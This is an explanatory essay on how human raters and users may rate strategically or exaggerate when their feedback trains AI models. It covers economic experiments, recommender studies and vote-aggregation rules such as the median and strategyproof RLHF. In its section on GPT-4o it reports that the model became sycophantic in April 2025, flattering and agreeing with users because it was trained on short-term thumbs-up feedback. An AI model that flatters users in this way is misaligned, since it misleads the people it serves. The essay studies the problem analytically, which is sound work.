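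That comparison is weak because each treatment had only about 30 dictators. Based on the reported standard errors, training for another pair could have changed the rate of selfish choices by about −10 to +15 percentage points, and the top of that range is as large as the effect of supplying only 1% of the data. A better test compares dictators who trained alone for another pair with those who supplied 1% of the data. Neither group had much financial reason to shape the algorithm, but the first chose selfishly 68.5% of the time and the second 80.3%, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors. This moderately supports the responsibility explanation.

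Dictators who supplied half the data behaved almost exactly like those who supplied 1%. If people adjusted their behaviour in proportion to their influence, the half-share group should have fallen between the 1% group and those who supplied all the data. Sharing the job with one other person may be enough to make people feel that the outcome isn't really up to them. If so, raters who share a model with thousands of others already feel this way, and adding more raters would make little difference.

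Klockmann and colleagues also asked some dictators to predict what an algorithm trained on other players' data would choose. Those who expected it to choose selfishly were more selfish themselves. The link was strongest among dictators who alone trained an algorithm for another pair. In the exaggeration model, a rater who expects others to push the result the wrong way pushes harder in the opposite direction, but these dictators seem to have followed what they expected of others. Alternatively, selfish people may simply assume that others are selfish.

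The companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), tested whether people choose differently when the algorithm will also make decisions for later participants. Only telling dictators this had no clear effect. They made selfish choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% in the baseline. Dictators in another group, who would also receive half of whatever the algorithm gave the dictator in a later pair, chose selfishly 73.0% of the time, which was not significantly different.

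The rate fell to 48.4% when there was an even chance that the extra payment would instead be half of what the later partner received. Self-interest doesn't explain the drop, because these dictators could still expect about 90% of their total pay to come from what the dictator's role earned. They also took about 14 seconds over each choice, compared with 10 for those who faced no such risk, which suggests they were thinking harder. Some of the effect probably came from imagining themselves in the partner's position, because a similar risk involving only their own pair's payoffs brought the rate down to 58.2%. The further fall to 48.4% was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

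This need not conflict with the ultimatum-game results, where people changed their behaviour for the sake of strangers, because the studies made different comparisons. In the ultimatum games, Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who had heard nothing about training. In the dictator games, everyone knew they were training an algorithm that would affect somebody's pay, and the researchers only increased the number of people affected. Neither team found that people were very sensitive to who would face the AI, as long as they ran no risk themselves. Someone carefully calculating the effects of their data would presumably care how many people it affected.

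### Does a larger pool mean more exaggeration?

The averaging model in the previous section predicts that raters will exaggerate more as the pool grows, because each report has less effect on the mean. The dictator games suggest that people with less influence try less hard to produce a good outcome for others. Both can be true because being generous in the games costs money, while the model includes no penalty for exaggerating.

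Suppose a rater dislikes misreporting. Their ideal result is one point above the average they expect from everyone else, and exaggerating by e points costs them c × e² in discomfort, on top of the usual squared loss when the result misses their ideal. In a pool of n raters, their best exaggeration is then

e = (n − 1) / (1 + c × n²)

If c is zero, the rater exaggerates by 4 points in a pool of 5 and by more in larger pools, until they reach the end of the scale. If c is 0.02, the best exaggeration is 0.9 points in a pool of 2, 2.7 in a pool of 5 and 3.0 in a pool of 10, but only 0.5 in a pool of 100 and 0.05 in a pool of 1,000. As the pool grows, the rater at first exaggerates more to make up for having less influence, but in a large pool they have so little influence that exaggerating isn't worth the discomfort.

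The cost of exaggerating probably varies between raters. It may be close to zero for a user pressing a thumbs-down button, and much higher for an annotator who takes pride in accuracy or could lose work after an audit. It may also be lower in larger pools. If sharing the job gives people an excuse to be selfish, it might also give them an excuse to misreport, and a large pool would then contain more exaggeration than the formula predicts for a fixed c.

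The dictator games can't settle this because they had no control group whose choices didn't train an algorithm. Dictators who were the only ones training an algorithm may have been unusually generous, just as the ultimatum players were unusually strict about fairness. In that case, sharing the training brought people back to their normal behaviour, and a developer might get more sincere data from a large pool of raters. But the dictators who shared the training may have been more selfish than usual, in which case the larger pool distorted the data.

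### From bargaining games to chatbot ratings

The experiments show that people act differently when they are training an AI, but none of these players was rating anything. Someone who rejects $2 isn't misreporting an opinion, because nobody has asked what they think of the offer. People may be more reluctant to change a judgement that they have been asked to give honestly. The players also had only two options in each round, so they couldn't exaggerate as a rater with a scale from 0 to 10 can.

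It was also fairly clear in these games what a better AI would do. Treiman told the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, in the article that Government Technology republished, that it isn't always clear, and gave the example of people who drive extra carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that never did so might be more dangerous. Raters who mark down flattery could similarly produce a model that is cold towards people who need encouragement. Other raters might push the model in the opposite direction because they like a warmer tone.

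Paid raters also work under conditions that the games didn't include. They may have detailed instructions, quality checks and a client they want to keep, which could discourage exaggeration. But they may also spend months with the same model and form strong views about its faults. The ultimatum players spent six minutes on the task, and in the 2023 experiments the researchers didn't tell them how the AI would learn from their choices.

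A more direct experiment would have hired annotators score real chatbot answers from 0 to 10. Some answers would have two versions, identical except that one opens with an undeserved compliment, and each annotator would see only one version of any answer. The average difference in score between the two versions would measure how heavily annotators penalise flattery.

The researchers would first ask each annotator whether chatbots flatter people too much or are too cold. They would then tell a random half that their scores will train a model, and the other half that their scores will go into an archive. Both statements should be true, so the researchers would have to train a small model on the first group's scores. Everyone would get the same pay, instructions and accuracy checks, so that the groups don't differ in effort or in the question they answer. Each annotator should be in only one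 group, because people who change their behaviour when training an AI can keep behaving that way after the training ends.

If annotators rate strategically, those who think chatbots flatter too much should penalise the compliment more when they are training a model, and those who find chatbots cold should penalise it less. If everyone in the training group became harsher, regardless of their view of chatbots, a sense of duty would be the more likely explanation.

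The researchers could also test the effect of pool size by telling some of the training group that they are one of five raters and others that they are one of a thousand. The researchers could tell another group that extreme scores will count no more than moderate ones. Annotators who exaggerate deliberately to gain influence should then give fewer zeros, while those acting on intuition should give about as many as they would have otherwise. At the end, the researchers should ask the annotators why they scored as they did.

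This would take more people than the dictator games used. If the effect were as large as in the first ultimatum experiment, the researchers would need about 120 annotators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need about 390 in each group. They would need even more to tell whether people with different views of chatbots respond differently.

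## What users do with recommender systems and chatbots

Recommender systems choose what a music, video or shopping service shows each person next, and they learn from what people click, like and skip. Giving this feedback is similar to pressing the thumbs under a chatbot's answer, so research on these users is closer to what AI raters do than the bargaining games are. But a like on a music service mainly changes that listener's own recommendations, while a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer may help train a model that everyone uses.

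### Choosing today's clicks for tomorrow's recommendations

Suppose a video site offers someone a cat clip they would enjoy, but they expect that clicking on it will make the site show them ten more, which they would soon tire of. Say the first clip is worth 1 to them, each further cat clip 0.3, and each clip from the site's usual mixture 0.5. Clicking is worth 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 in total and scrolling past is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5, so they scroll past a clip they wanted to watch.

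*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls users naive if they simply click on what they want, and strategic if they respond in whatever way leads to the best recommendations in the long run. In the paper's model, the platform first commits to an algorithm. The user, who knows the algorithm, then chooses how to respond to its recommendations, and the platform revises its estimate of the user after each response. Because a strategic user cares about which recommendations they eventually get and not how soon they get them, the platform is unlikely to remove the incentive to act strategically by waiting before it uses the data.

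This kind of steering can help a platform whose interests are close enough to the user's, because a strategic user supplies hints that the algorithm would otherwise miss. But it causes problems when the platform changes its algorithm. The platform's records suggest that the user doesn't like cats, so a better algorithm, which could have offered one cat clip a day, will offer none. Cen and colleagues show that strategic data can mislead a platform so badly that considering more kinds of user, which would normally improve its estimates, leaves it worse off.

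AI developers face a similar problem if they reuse old ratings. A rater who gives zeros to slightly flattering answers is correcting the model in use at the time. If the developer then trains a much less flattering successor on those zeros, they correct for a fault it mostly lacks, and it may turn out curt.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes another model, by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in which users exaggerate how much their tastes differ from other people's. This affects minorities in particular. For example, a jazz listener who also enjoys pop might never click "like" on a pop song, for fear that the service will take them for just another pop fan.

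*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly pick what they like best, and that strategic behaviour will be limited if it exists at all. It allows for an exception when users believe a system is promoting content regardless of their interests. A rater who thinks a chatbot flatters people to keep them talking is in roughly that position.

### An experiment with a music player

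Cen and colleagues tested for strategic behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after dropping those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player always chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour didn't affect its choices.

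Half the participants learned that an algorithm would study their behaviour and recommend music to them at the end. The others learned only that the study would use their behaviour to find out what music the general population likes. Those expecting recommendations spent less time on each song, liked or disliked 3.6 more songs in a session, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked on the player's other controls 6.9 more times. The effect on likes and dislikes was larger among people who often used music services, who presumably had more to gain from good recommendations.

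Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told others that it would give more weight to how long people listened, and told the rest neither. Participants who were told that likes and dislikes would count more used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time would. The uninformed group fell in between.

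Average listening times hardly differed between these groups. But people who thought listening time counted seemed to vary it more from song to song, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). Exaggeration would produce this pattern if people were listening longer to songs they liked and cutting short the ones they didn't.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains everything. Each person saw only one version of the incentive, so they couldn't easily guess what the researchers had told the other half. People told that listening time counted used likes and dislikes less, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. When participants expected recommendations, those under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older ones mainly pressed more buttons.

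One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people press like to get better recommendations, being told that likes count should matter most to those who will receive recommendations, but the researchers found no significant evidence of this. People who expected nothing for themselves may have done what they thought the instructions suggested. Or they may have wanted to give the researchers an accurate picture of what the public likes, which would make them more like someone rating a shared model.

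These results also don't show that people gave false ratings. Someone who likes three more songs because likes now count may enjoy all three. The researchers could measure how much people adapted, but they had no record of each person's true opinions to compare the ratings with.

The survey at the end of the study gives clearer examples of insincere ratings. The researchers asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms on their own platforms or hide things from them. One participant had hated a Blink-182 song during the study but gave it a "like" anyway, hoping to hear similar bands. Another often gave a thumbs-up to mediocre songs by artists they otherwise loved. These ratings were strictly strategic, though the raters wanted better recommendations for themselves.

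People also hid their tastes and activity. Some withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't fill their feed with similar music. Others used private browsing, or kept several accounts so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations. One person tried to be unpredictable by liking videos they disliked and disliking ones they enjoyed.

About 47% of participants described steering their recommendations, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also suggested examples of steering. People can also steer without giving false ratings, for instance by opening a private window.

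### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and GPT-4o

User ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy agreement at first and regret it later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

In a longer account later that week, OpenAI said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change in the update, including the new signal based on these ratings, had looked beneficial by itself.

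The episode is evidence that ratings influenced the model, but not that raters were acting strategically. Sincere ratings are enough to explain it, since if people liked agreeable answers, their ratings would reward agreement without anyone trying to steer the model. Anyone who was strategically marking down flattery at the time would have been trying to make the model less agreeable, and failing.

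### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A few months later, users did organise to influence OpenAI's decisions about the same model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. In late January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February despite renewed protests.

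Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% appealed to trust or an emotional bond, 31% to its style of conversation, and a quarter to wider public value, such as accessibility. These stated reasons may not be people's full motives, but many campaigners evidently believed they were defending something good for others as well as themselves.

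Much of what the #keep4o campaigners valued in the model is what other people call flattery. The campaigners rejected that description in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) and called the model a support for neurodivergent people. Well-intentioned raters who mark down warm answers would be working against them.

The campaigners used petitions, collected testimonies, surveyed users, appealed to US regulators and called for a mass cancellation of subscriptions on the day the old model was retired. In a May 2026 case file, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, the #Keep4o Community proposed a paid tier for the model.

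These accounts contain no evidence that the campaigners also used ChatGPT's rating buttons. Wu classed about 11% of the interpretable posts as collective action, which covers petitions and coordinated actions, but neither Wu nor Lai reports any organised rating. Users did vote on questions when OpenAI held a question-and-answer session on Reddit, and The Decoder reported that many of the most upvoted questions went unanswered, but those votes did not rate a model's answers.

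Rating buttons would have been a poor way to bring back a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. A thumbs-down for GPT-5 might have changed GPT-5, but it could hardly have restored the withdrawn model, and the public would never have seen the rating. Some users may have tried anyway by quietly marking down every answer, but a study of public posts would not detect them.

Usage was a more promising way to influence OpenAI. When the company restored GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that it would "watch usage to determine how long to support it", as quoted on Willison's blog. This gave supporters a reason to choose GPT-4o even for tasks that another model would have done as well. If they did, it wasn't enough. By early 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are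 building DIY versions*, estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The campaigners objected that OpenAI's percentage counted the many free users who had no access to the model.

The campaigners did exaggerate in their arguments. In its press release, the #keep4o movement wrote that Lai's analysis "proves" the uprising was predictable, and that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join. Lai found that 51.6% of posts describing the change as forced on users also made claims about rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. But only 31 posts described it that way, and Lai treats the result as suggestive and doesn't claim causation. Everyone in the sample had already posted under the hashtag, so the study can't show who joins. The press release alone doesn't show whether the campaigners misread the study or knowingly overstated it. A developer who sees a rating of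 zero likewise can't tell from the score alone whether the rater meant it or was exaggerating.

### How few users it takes

A small group of users can achieve a lot by protesting publicly. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and each account averaged almost ten posts. Public protest helped bring GPT-4o back in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI also took account of users who preferred the old model's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

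Small groups of users can also influence a model through their ratings. A small trial helped persuade OpenAI to launch the April 2025 update, and each user in it had far more influence on the launch than an ordinary user has on training. Those users could exploit their influence only if they knew they were in a trial. OpenAI later said it might add an opt-in phase in which interested users give direct feedback before a launch. These volunteers would know that their opinions counted, and people with strong views about the model would probably be the most eager to take part.

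In training, a group's influence depends on its share of the ratings, which can be much larger than its share of the users. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1% of them rate one answer a week, giving 10,000 ratings a week. If 500 campaigners each rate four answers a day, they add 14,000 more. The campaigners would then supply 58% of the ratings, despite being only one in two thousand users. If the developer counted only one rating per account each week, their share would fall to about 5%.

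### What the platform can't see

A platform records ratings but not the sincere opinions behind them. Suppose 30% of the ratings on flattering answers are thumbs-down. Perhaps 30% of raters dislike those answers, or perhaps 20% do and another 10% think the answers are fine but want the model to flatter less. The data would be identical in both cases, and collecting more ratings would not show which is true.

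Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If a new recommendation algorithm attracts more likes, users may be enjoying its choices more or, as Cen and colleagues point out, enjoying them less and pressing "like" more often to correct it. A platform can turn to behaviour that users don't think of as feedback, such as how long they look at a post. But in their theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues warn that users who find out may adjust that behaviour too, and trust the platform less.

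They recommend removing the reason to steer. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to behave strategically and guarantees them some minimum benefit. One of their suggestions is to let people choose between algorithms. OpenAI has moved in this direction by letting users choose ChatGPT's tone and adjust its warmth. Someone who can get a less flattering assistant by changing a setting has less need to rate strategically for their own sake, but a rater who worries about what flattery does to other people still has the same reason to do so.

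A randomised experiment like the one with the music player can show how much ratings change on average when people learn how the platform uses them, but not which people changed their ratings. If some people exaggerated upwards and others downwards, the average change may be close to zero even when many changed their ratings.

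## Choosing a rating scale and a rule for combining ratings

A developer who can't tell strategic ratings from sincere ones can still make exaggeration less effective. The two easiest changes are to the rating scale and to the rule for combining ratings.

### What a yes-or-no question prevents

If a developer asks only whether the ideal level of caution in medical answers is above the middle of the scale, a rater whose ideal is slightly above the middle can answer yes but can't exaggerate how far above it is. Answering no would move the result in the wrong direction, so the honest answer is also the best one for the rater. Kawamura proves that honest yes-or-no answers are an equilibrium in the averaging model, however many people take part.

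Yes-or-no answers also lose detail. Raters with ideals of 5.5 and 9.5 both say yes, so the developer has to treat both as about 7.5. In Kawamura's model, on a scale from 0 to 10, yes-or-no answers leave a typical error of 1.4 points in estimating each rater's ideal. Honest whole-number scores would cut that error to 0.3. But with five strategic raters, a finer scale would cut it only to about 1.3, because they would bunch their scores near the ends.

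The same applies to questionnaires with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". By Kawamura's formula, nearly everyone in a group of a hundred would choose one of the two "strongly" options.

A rater can still give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Kawamura also considers people who want a higher result than the decision maker would want if she knew what they know. If each of five raters leans towards caution by one point out of ten, they switch from no to yes at 3.9 instead of 5, so a rater whose view falls between those two numbers says yes when the honest answer is no. If the lean exceeds 4.5 points, everyone says yes and the developer learns nothing. A rater who believes that colleagues overlook the harm done by flattery may lean this way. Kawamura assumes that the decision maker knows the size of the lean and allows for it, which a developer usually couldn't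 do.

Thumbs are more exposed to this problem because they record whether the rater thinks an answer is good, not which way the model should move. The rater who sincerely gave a slightly flattering reply 7 out of 10 would presumably press thumbs-up, so to discourage flattery they have to contradict their own opinion and press thumbs-down. Some people who would exaggerate a score may be unwilling to do that, but those who are willing gain more influence than they would by changing a score. In a pool of 100 ratings, changing a 7 to a 0 moves the mean by 0.7% of the scale, while changing a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down moves the approval rate by one percentage point.

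### Four ways to rate one reply

The table shows how that rater might use four common forms. In the two forms that compare replies, the alternative is the same reply without the compliment.

| Form | Sincere rating | Strategic rating | What the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Up | Down | How good the reply is |
| Pairwise choice | Prefers the plain version | The same | How much better it is |
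| Strength of preference | Plain version slightly better | Plain version much better | How good either reply is |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 7 | 0 | Which part was at fault |

The pairwise choice does best here because the sincere answer already pushes the model as far as one comparison can. But if the plain reply also gave worse advice, the rater might choose it to discourage flattery, despite sincerely preferring the flattering reply. A developer worried about strategic ratings on one trait can therefore collect pairs that differ only in that trait.

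Choices between such pairs don't show how strongly raters prefer one version. If 99% of raters find the plain version slightly better, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 4.6, the same as if those raters found the compliment intolerable. With a strength-of-preference scale, the developer can aim for a smaller gap when people say "slightly better", but raters can then exaggerate again. One compromise is to train only on the choices and use the stated strengths to check the result. Raters who know this have less reason to inflate the strengths.

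### Why the median resists exaggeration

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) states the result for an odd number of voters, so there is always a single middle report.

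The panel with ideals of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 shows why the median works. The median is the middle number when the reports are in order, which here is 5. It stays at 5 when the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, even though the same exaggeration raised the mean.

Nobody else can gain by exaggerating either. When the other four reports are put in order, a rater's own report becomes the median if it falls between the middle two. Otherwise the median is whichever of those two is nearer to it. An honest rater therefore gets their ideal result if it lies between the middle two, and otherwise gets the nearer of the two, which is the closest result to their ideal that any report could produce. For the rater at 4, the others report 5, 5, 6 and 8, so the middle two are 5 and 6. An honest 4 gives a median of 5, and a different report could only leave it there or raise it towards 6. This holds whatever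 the others report, so raters don't have to guess what the others will do.

The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how far away the other reports are, but this is also its main weakness. Suppose three raters want a caution level of 2, mostly for convenience, and two nurses want 10 because they have seen careless advice harm patients. The median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the nurses wanted only 3. The mean is 5.2, which gives the nurses some influence, although even the mean reflects only how far people's ideals are from the result, not how much they care.

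A developer can give a minority more weight and keep the rule strategyproof by adding fixed reports to the real ones. With five raters, these could be 2, 4, 6 and 8. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) call these phantom voters in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*. A rater still can't change the two middle values of the other eight numbers, so honesty is still best. In the example with the nurses, the median of all nine numbers is 4. The mean of the five ratings would also end up at 4 if everybody exaggerated as far as it helped them, whereas the median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The results match because 2, 4, 6 and 8 are the fixed numbers in Renault and Trannoy's formula for strategic averaging.

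### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean looks like a simpler compromise. The developer drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, as some sports do with judges' marks. On the panel of five, the trimmed mean is 5.33 if everyone reports honestly. The rater whose honest score is 8 can't raise it by reporting 10, because the developer drops that rater's score either way.

But the rater at 6 can still raise the trimmed mean by exaggerating, even though the rater at 8 no longer can. If the rater at 6 reports 10, the rule drops that 10 and counts the 8 instead, so the trimmed mean rises to exactly 6. The other raters then have reason to respond, and the five reports can end up at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, as they did under the ordinary mean.

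Louis and colleagues prove that, in general, everyone whose ideal differs from the result reports one end of the scale, unless trimming removes everything except the median. They consider only equilibria in which no group of voters could all do better by changing their reports together. Without that restriction, almost anything can be an equilibrium under trimming. For example, if all five voters report 9, no single voter can change the result.

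Trimming also moves the strategic result towards the median ideal and away from the centre of the scale. In one of their examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the voters' ideals are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5. Strategic voters would produce 4.0 under the mean, 3.3 under the trimmed mean and 2.5 under the median. A developer who trims to get moderate results may therefore get more extreme ones.

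They tested this with 135 students in Cyprus, 45 under each rule. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each student earned more the closer the result was to the number the researchers had assigned them. Everyone knew the others' assigned numbers and could watch their votes change on screen until time ran out.

| Rule | Average distance of votes from the voter's ideal | Average distance of the result from the median ideal |
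|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest vote | 19.5 | 13.3 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.3 |

Trimming did not significantly reduce misreporting overall. It helped a little with the two people in each group who had the most extreme ideals, moving their votes about two points closer to those ideals. Under both kinds of mean, most votes were at an end of the scale.

### How people vote under the mean and the median

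Other experiments find widespread exaggeration when responses are averaged, though people take time to learn it. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) gave participants preferences about the quantity of a public good and tested whether they would misreport them. Puppe and Rollmann cite the results as evidence of extreme voting. This is consistent with the milder misreporting that Renault and Trannoy describe if many people exaggerated but fewer went to the end of the scale.

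In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018), 168 people in groups of 21 voted for positions on a line from 0 to 20. The outcome was the mean of the group's votes, and people earned more the closer it was to their assigned position. Among those who knew how the assigned positions were distributed, 44% of votes were at the end of the line on the voter's own side and only 9% were exactly honest. These figures exclude people assigned to 0, 10 or 20, whose honest and strategic votes were the same. People assigned near the middle voted for the end 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those assigned near the ends, who had more to gain from doing so.

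Among another 84 people, who voted under the median, the honest share was higher, at about 20%, but it did not grow with experience. Puppe and Rollmann found similar figures in a more complicated task. They asked 120 people, in groups of five, to divide 100 units of money among three projects. About 6% of votes were exactly honest under the mean and 19% under a version of the median. When people voted under the mean without knowing each other's preferences, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

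A rule that makes honesty the best strategy evidently doesn't make most people honest. One reason is that under the median most people can misreport without changing the result. If the result will be 5, someone who wants 8 can report 6, 8 or 10 and it will still be 5. In the study by Louis and colleagues, the people with the most extreme ideals voted about 19 points away from those ideals under the median, much as they did under the mean. But the person with the middle ideal, whose vote usually decided the result, was off by less than 3 points.

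The median therefore protected the combined rating from exaggeration much better than it protected the individual scores. A panel's median may be sound even when most of its scores are exaggerated, so a developer who reused the separate scores to train a reward model or judge the raters would bring the exaggeration back.

These experiments probably overstate how much raters exaggerate. The researchers assigned people preferences and paid them more the closer the result came to those preferences, so nobody had to misstate a real opinion. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students at a German university divide real money between a campus bike shop and a garden project, using either the mean or the median. They report much less strategic voting than the laboratory results suggest. A developer whose raters behave like these students would gain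 less from switching to the median, which would still give minorities less weight than the mean does.

### What to show raters

What people know about each other can matter as much as the rule. Kube and Puppe (2009) studied this in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* using the Borda count, the voting rule that a pooled reward model resembles. Their 144 participants voted on four options in committees of three. One member of each committee knew what the other two preferred and could make their favourite win instead of their second choice by ranking the likely winner last.

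When this member knew only the others' preferences, 11% to 17% tried it. When the member also saw the others' votes, 50% to 52% of those who had an opportunity took it. Almost half of those who couldn't see the votes instead moved their second choice to the top, mostly to keep anything worse from winning. Those votes were also insincere, but they helped the option that honest voting would have chosen. In a follow-up with 96 new participants who knew nothing about one another, 81% of people in the same role voted honestly, compared with 31% of the informed members.

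A developer should therefore not show raters each other's scores, or a running average, before they submit their own. Knowing only what kinds of opinion other raters hold seems less harmful, though the evidence is mixed. De Sinopoli and colleagues found that this knowledge made no overall difference, while Puppe and Rollmann found it reduced honesty under the mean. The different tasks may explain the different results. On a single line, people can guess that the average will be near the middle, but with three projects they need to know more before they can tell which way to exaggerate.

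Learning the result after each round had a clearer effect. Before De Sinopoli and colleagues gave any such feedback, only about a quarter of votes were at an end of the line. Among people who didn't know the others' positions, the share rose from 30% to 51% within five rounds. It dropped when they received new positions, so they had apparently learned what worked from one position rather than a general strategy. Raters who score the same model for months stay in roughly one position, so a developer who shows them each answer's final score gives them the practice they need to exaggerate effectively. The developer could instead give feedback on practice answers whose scores aren't used in training.

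Whether a developer should explain the combining rule to raters depends on the rule. Telling raters that the developer averages their scores reminds them that an extreme score counts for more, but keeping quiet won't achieve much, since many people would guess it. If the developer uses a median, it should tell raters directly that moving a score further from the median on the same side has no extra effect, because people in the experiments did not become more honest with practice. None of these experiments tested such a message, but it would be easy to try.

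### Answers that differ in many respects

Moulin's theorem concerns a single number, such as how cautious a model should be. Answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and taking the median of each quality separately can give absurd results. In Rollmann's example from *Voting over Resource Allocation*, three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, so the median for every project is zero. Similarly, if one rater wants only examples, another only caveats and a third only encouragement, the median answer is empty.

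The medians can also add up to more than the total. Suppose three raters are dividing a 100-word answer among these parts. Each wants 50 words on two parts and none on the third, and each leaves out a different part. The median for every part is then 50 words, so the medians add up to 150. Puppe and Rollmann handled this in their budget experiment by scaling the medians to fit the total, but the scaling lets people manipulate the result again.

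In one of their examples, five people want to split 100 units as (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which are scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75 to total 100. If the first person reports (35, 35, 30) instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and doubling them gives the 20, 20 and 60 that person wanted. None of the participants in the first person's role found this strategy, so a rule can be open to manipulation in theory and still be fairly safe with people who have little time to study it.

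A better formula won't remove the problem completely. Kube and Puppe cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which says that with three or more possible outcomes and no restriction on what people may prefer, only a dictatorship is strategyproof. The median can be strategyproof when people are choosing one number, because they often have one ideal value and like other values less the further they are from it. Preferences about whole answers may not follow this pattern. For example, someone may like a warm tone in an accurate answer but prefer a cold one if the answer is wrong, so they have no single ideal level of warmth.

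Ordinary rating also differs from the theorem's setting because the result a person wants isn't always their opinion of the answer, and the median gives them a reason to report the result they want. A rater who thinks a flattering reply deserves 7 may still want it to receive 0. If four colleagues score the reply 5, 6, 8 and 9, entering 0 instead of 7 lowers the median from 7 to 6, and would lower the mean from 7 to 5.6. The rater still gains by entering 0 under the median, but moves the result less than under the mean. If only one person rates each answer, the median is that person's score, so it doesn't limit their influence.

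## Training methods and payments that make sincere rating worthwhile

Using the median rating limits how far one rater can move the score of one answer. But raters who exaggerate care about how the finished model behaves, which depends on many ratings of many qualities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines whether a training method could still make honesty each rater's best strategy when the goal is to influence the model's overall behavior.

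### A feature nobody cares about

The paper describes each answer by a list of features, which could include accuracy, warmth and length. Each of k raters gives every feature a fixed weight, and an answer's reward for that rater is the weighted sum of its features. Raters don't state their weights, so the developer infers them from each rater's choices between n pairs of answers, which follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic rater chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across raters, which economists call social welfare.

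A rater can gain by claiming to dislike what other raters like. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. A gives the two raters a total reward of 1 and B gives them 0.75, so the developer should prefer A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper shows that the same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximise the reward of the worst-off rater.

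A second lie can do far more damage. Suppose there are five raters and no weight can exceed 10. Four of them give accuracy a weight of 2.5 and care about nothing else. The fifth cares only about formality, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points.

| | Accuracy | Formality | Bullet points | Total reward, honest weights | Total reward, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
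| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 9.95 |

The fifth rater gets nothing from answer A and 0.1 from answer B. If they label as though they gave bullet points a weight of 10 and formality a weight of 0, B appears slightly better than A. The true total then falls from 9.9 to 0.1, while the rater gains only 0.1. In practice, the rater would lie by choosing the answer with more bullet points almost every time.

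This is a worst case, and the lie works only because the other raters' preferences are mild compared with the maximum. If all four gave accuracy a weight of 10, answer A would score 39.6 and the lie would fail. A well-intentioned rater is unlikely to make this trade knowingly but might make it by accident, because they can't see how much the others lose.

### Why honesty and good outcomes pull apart

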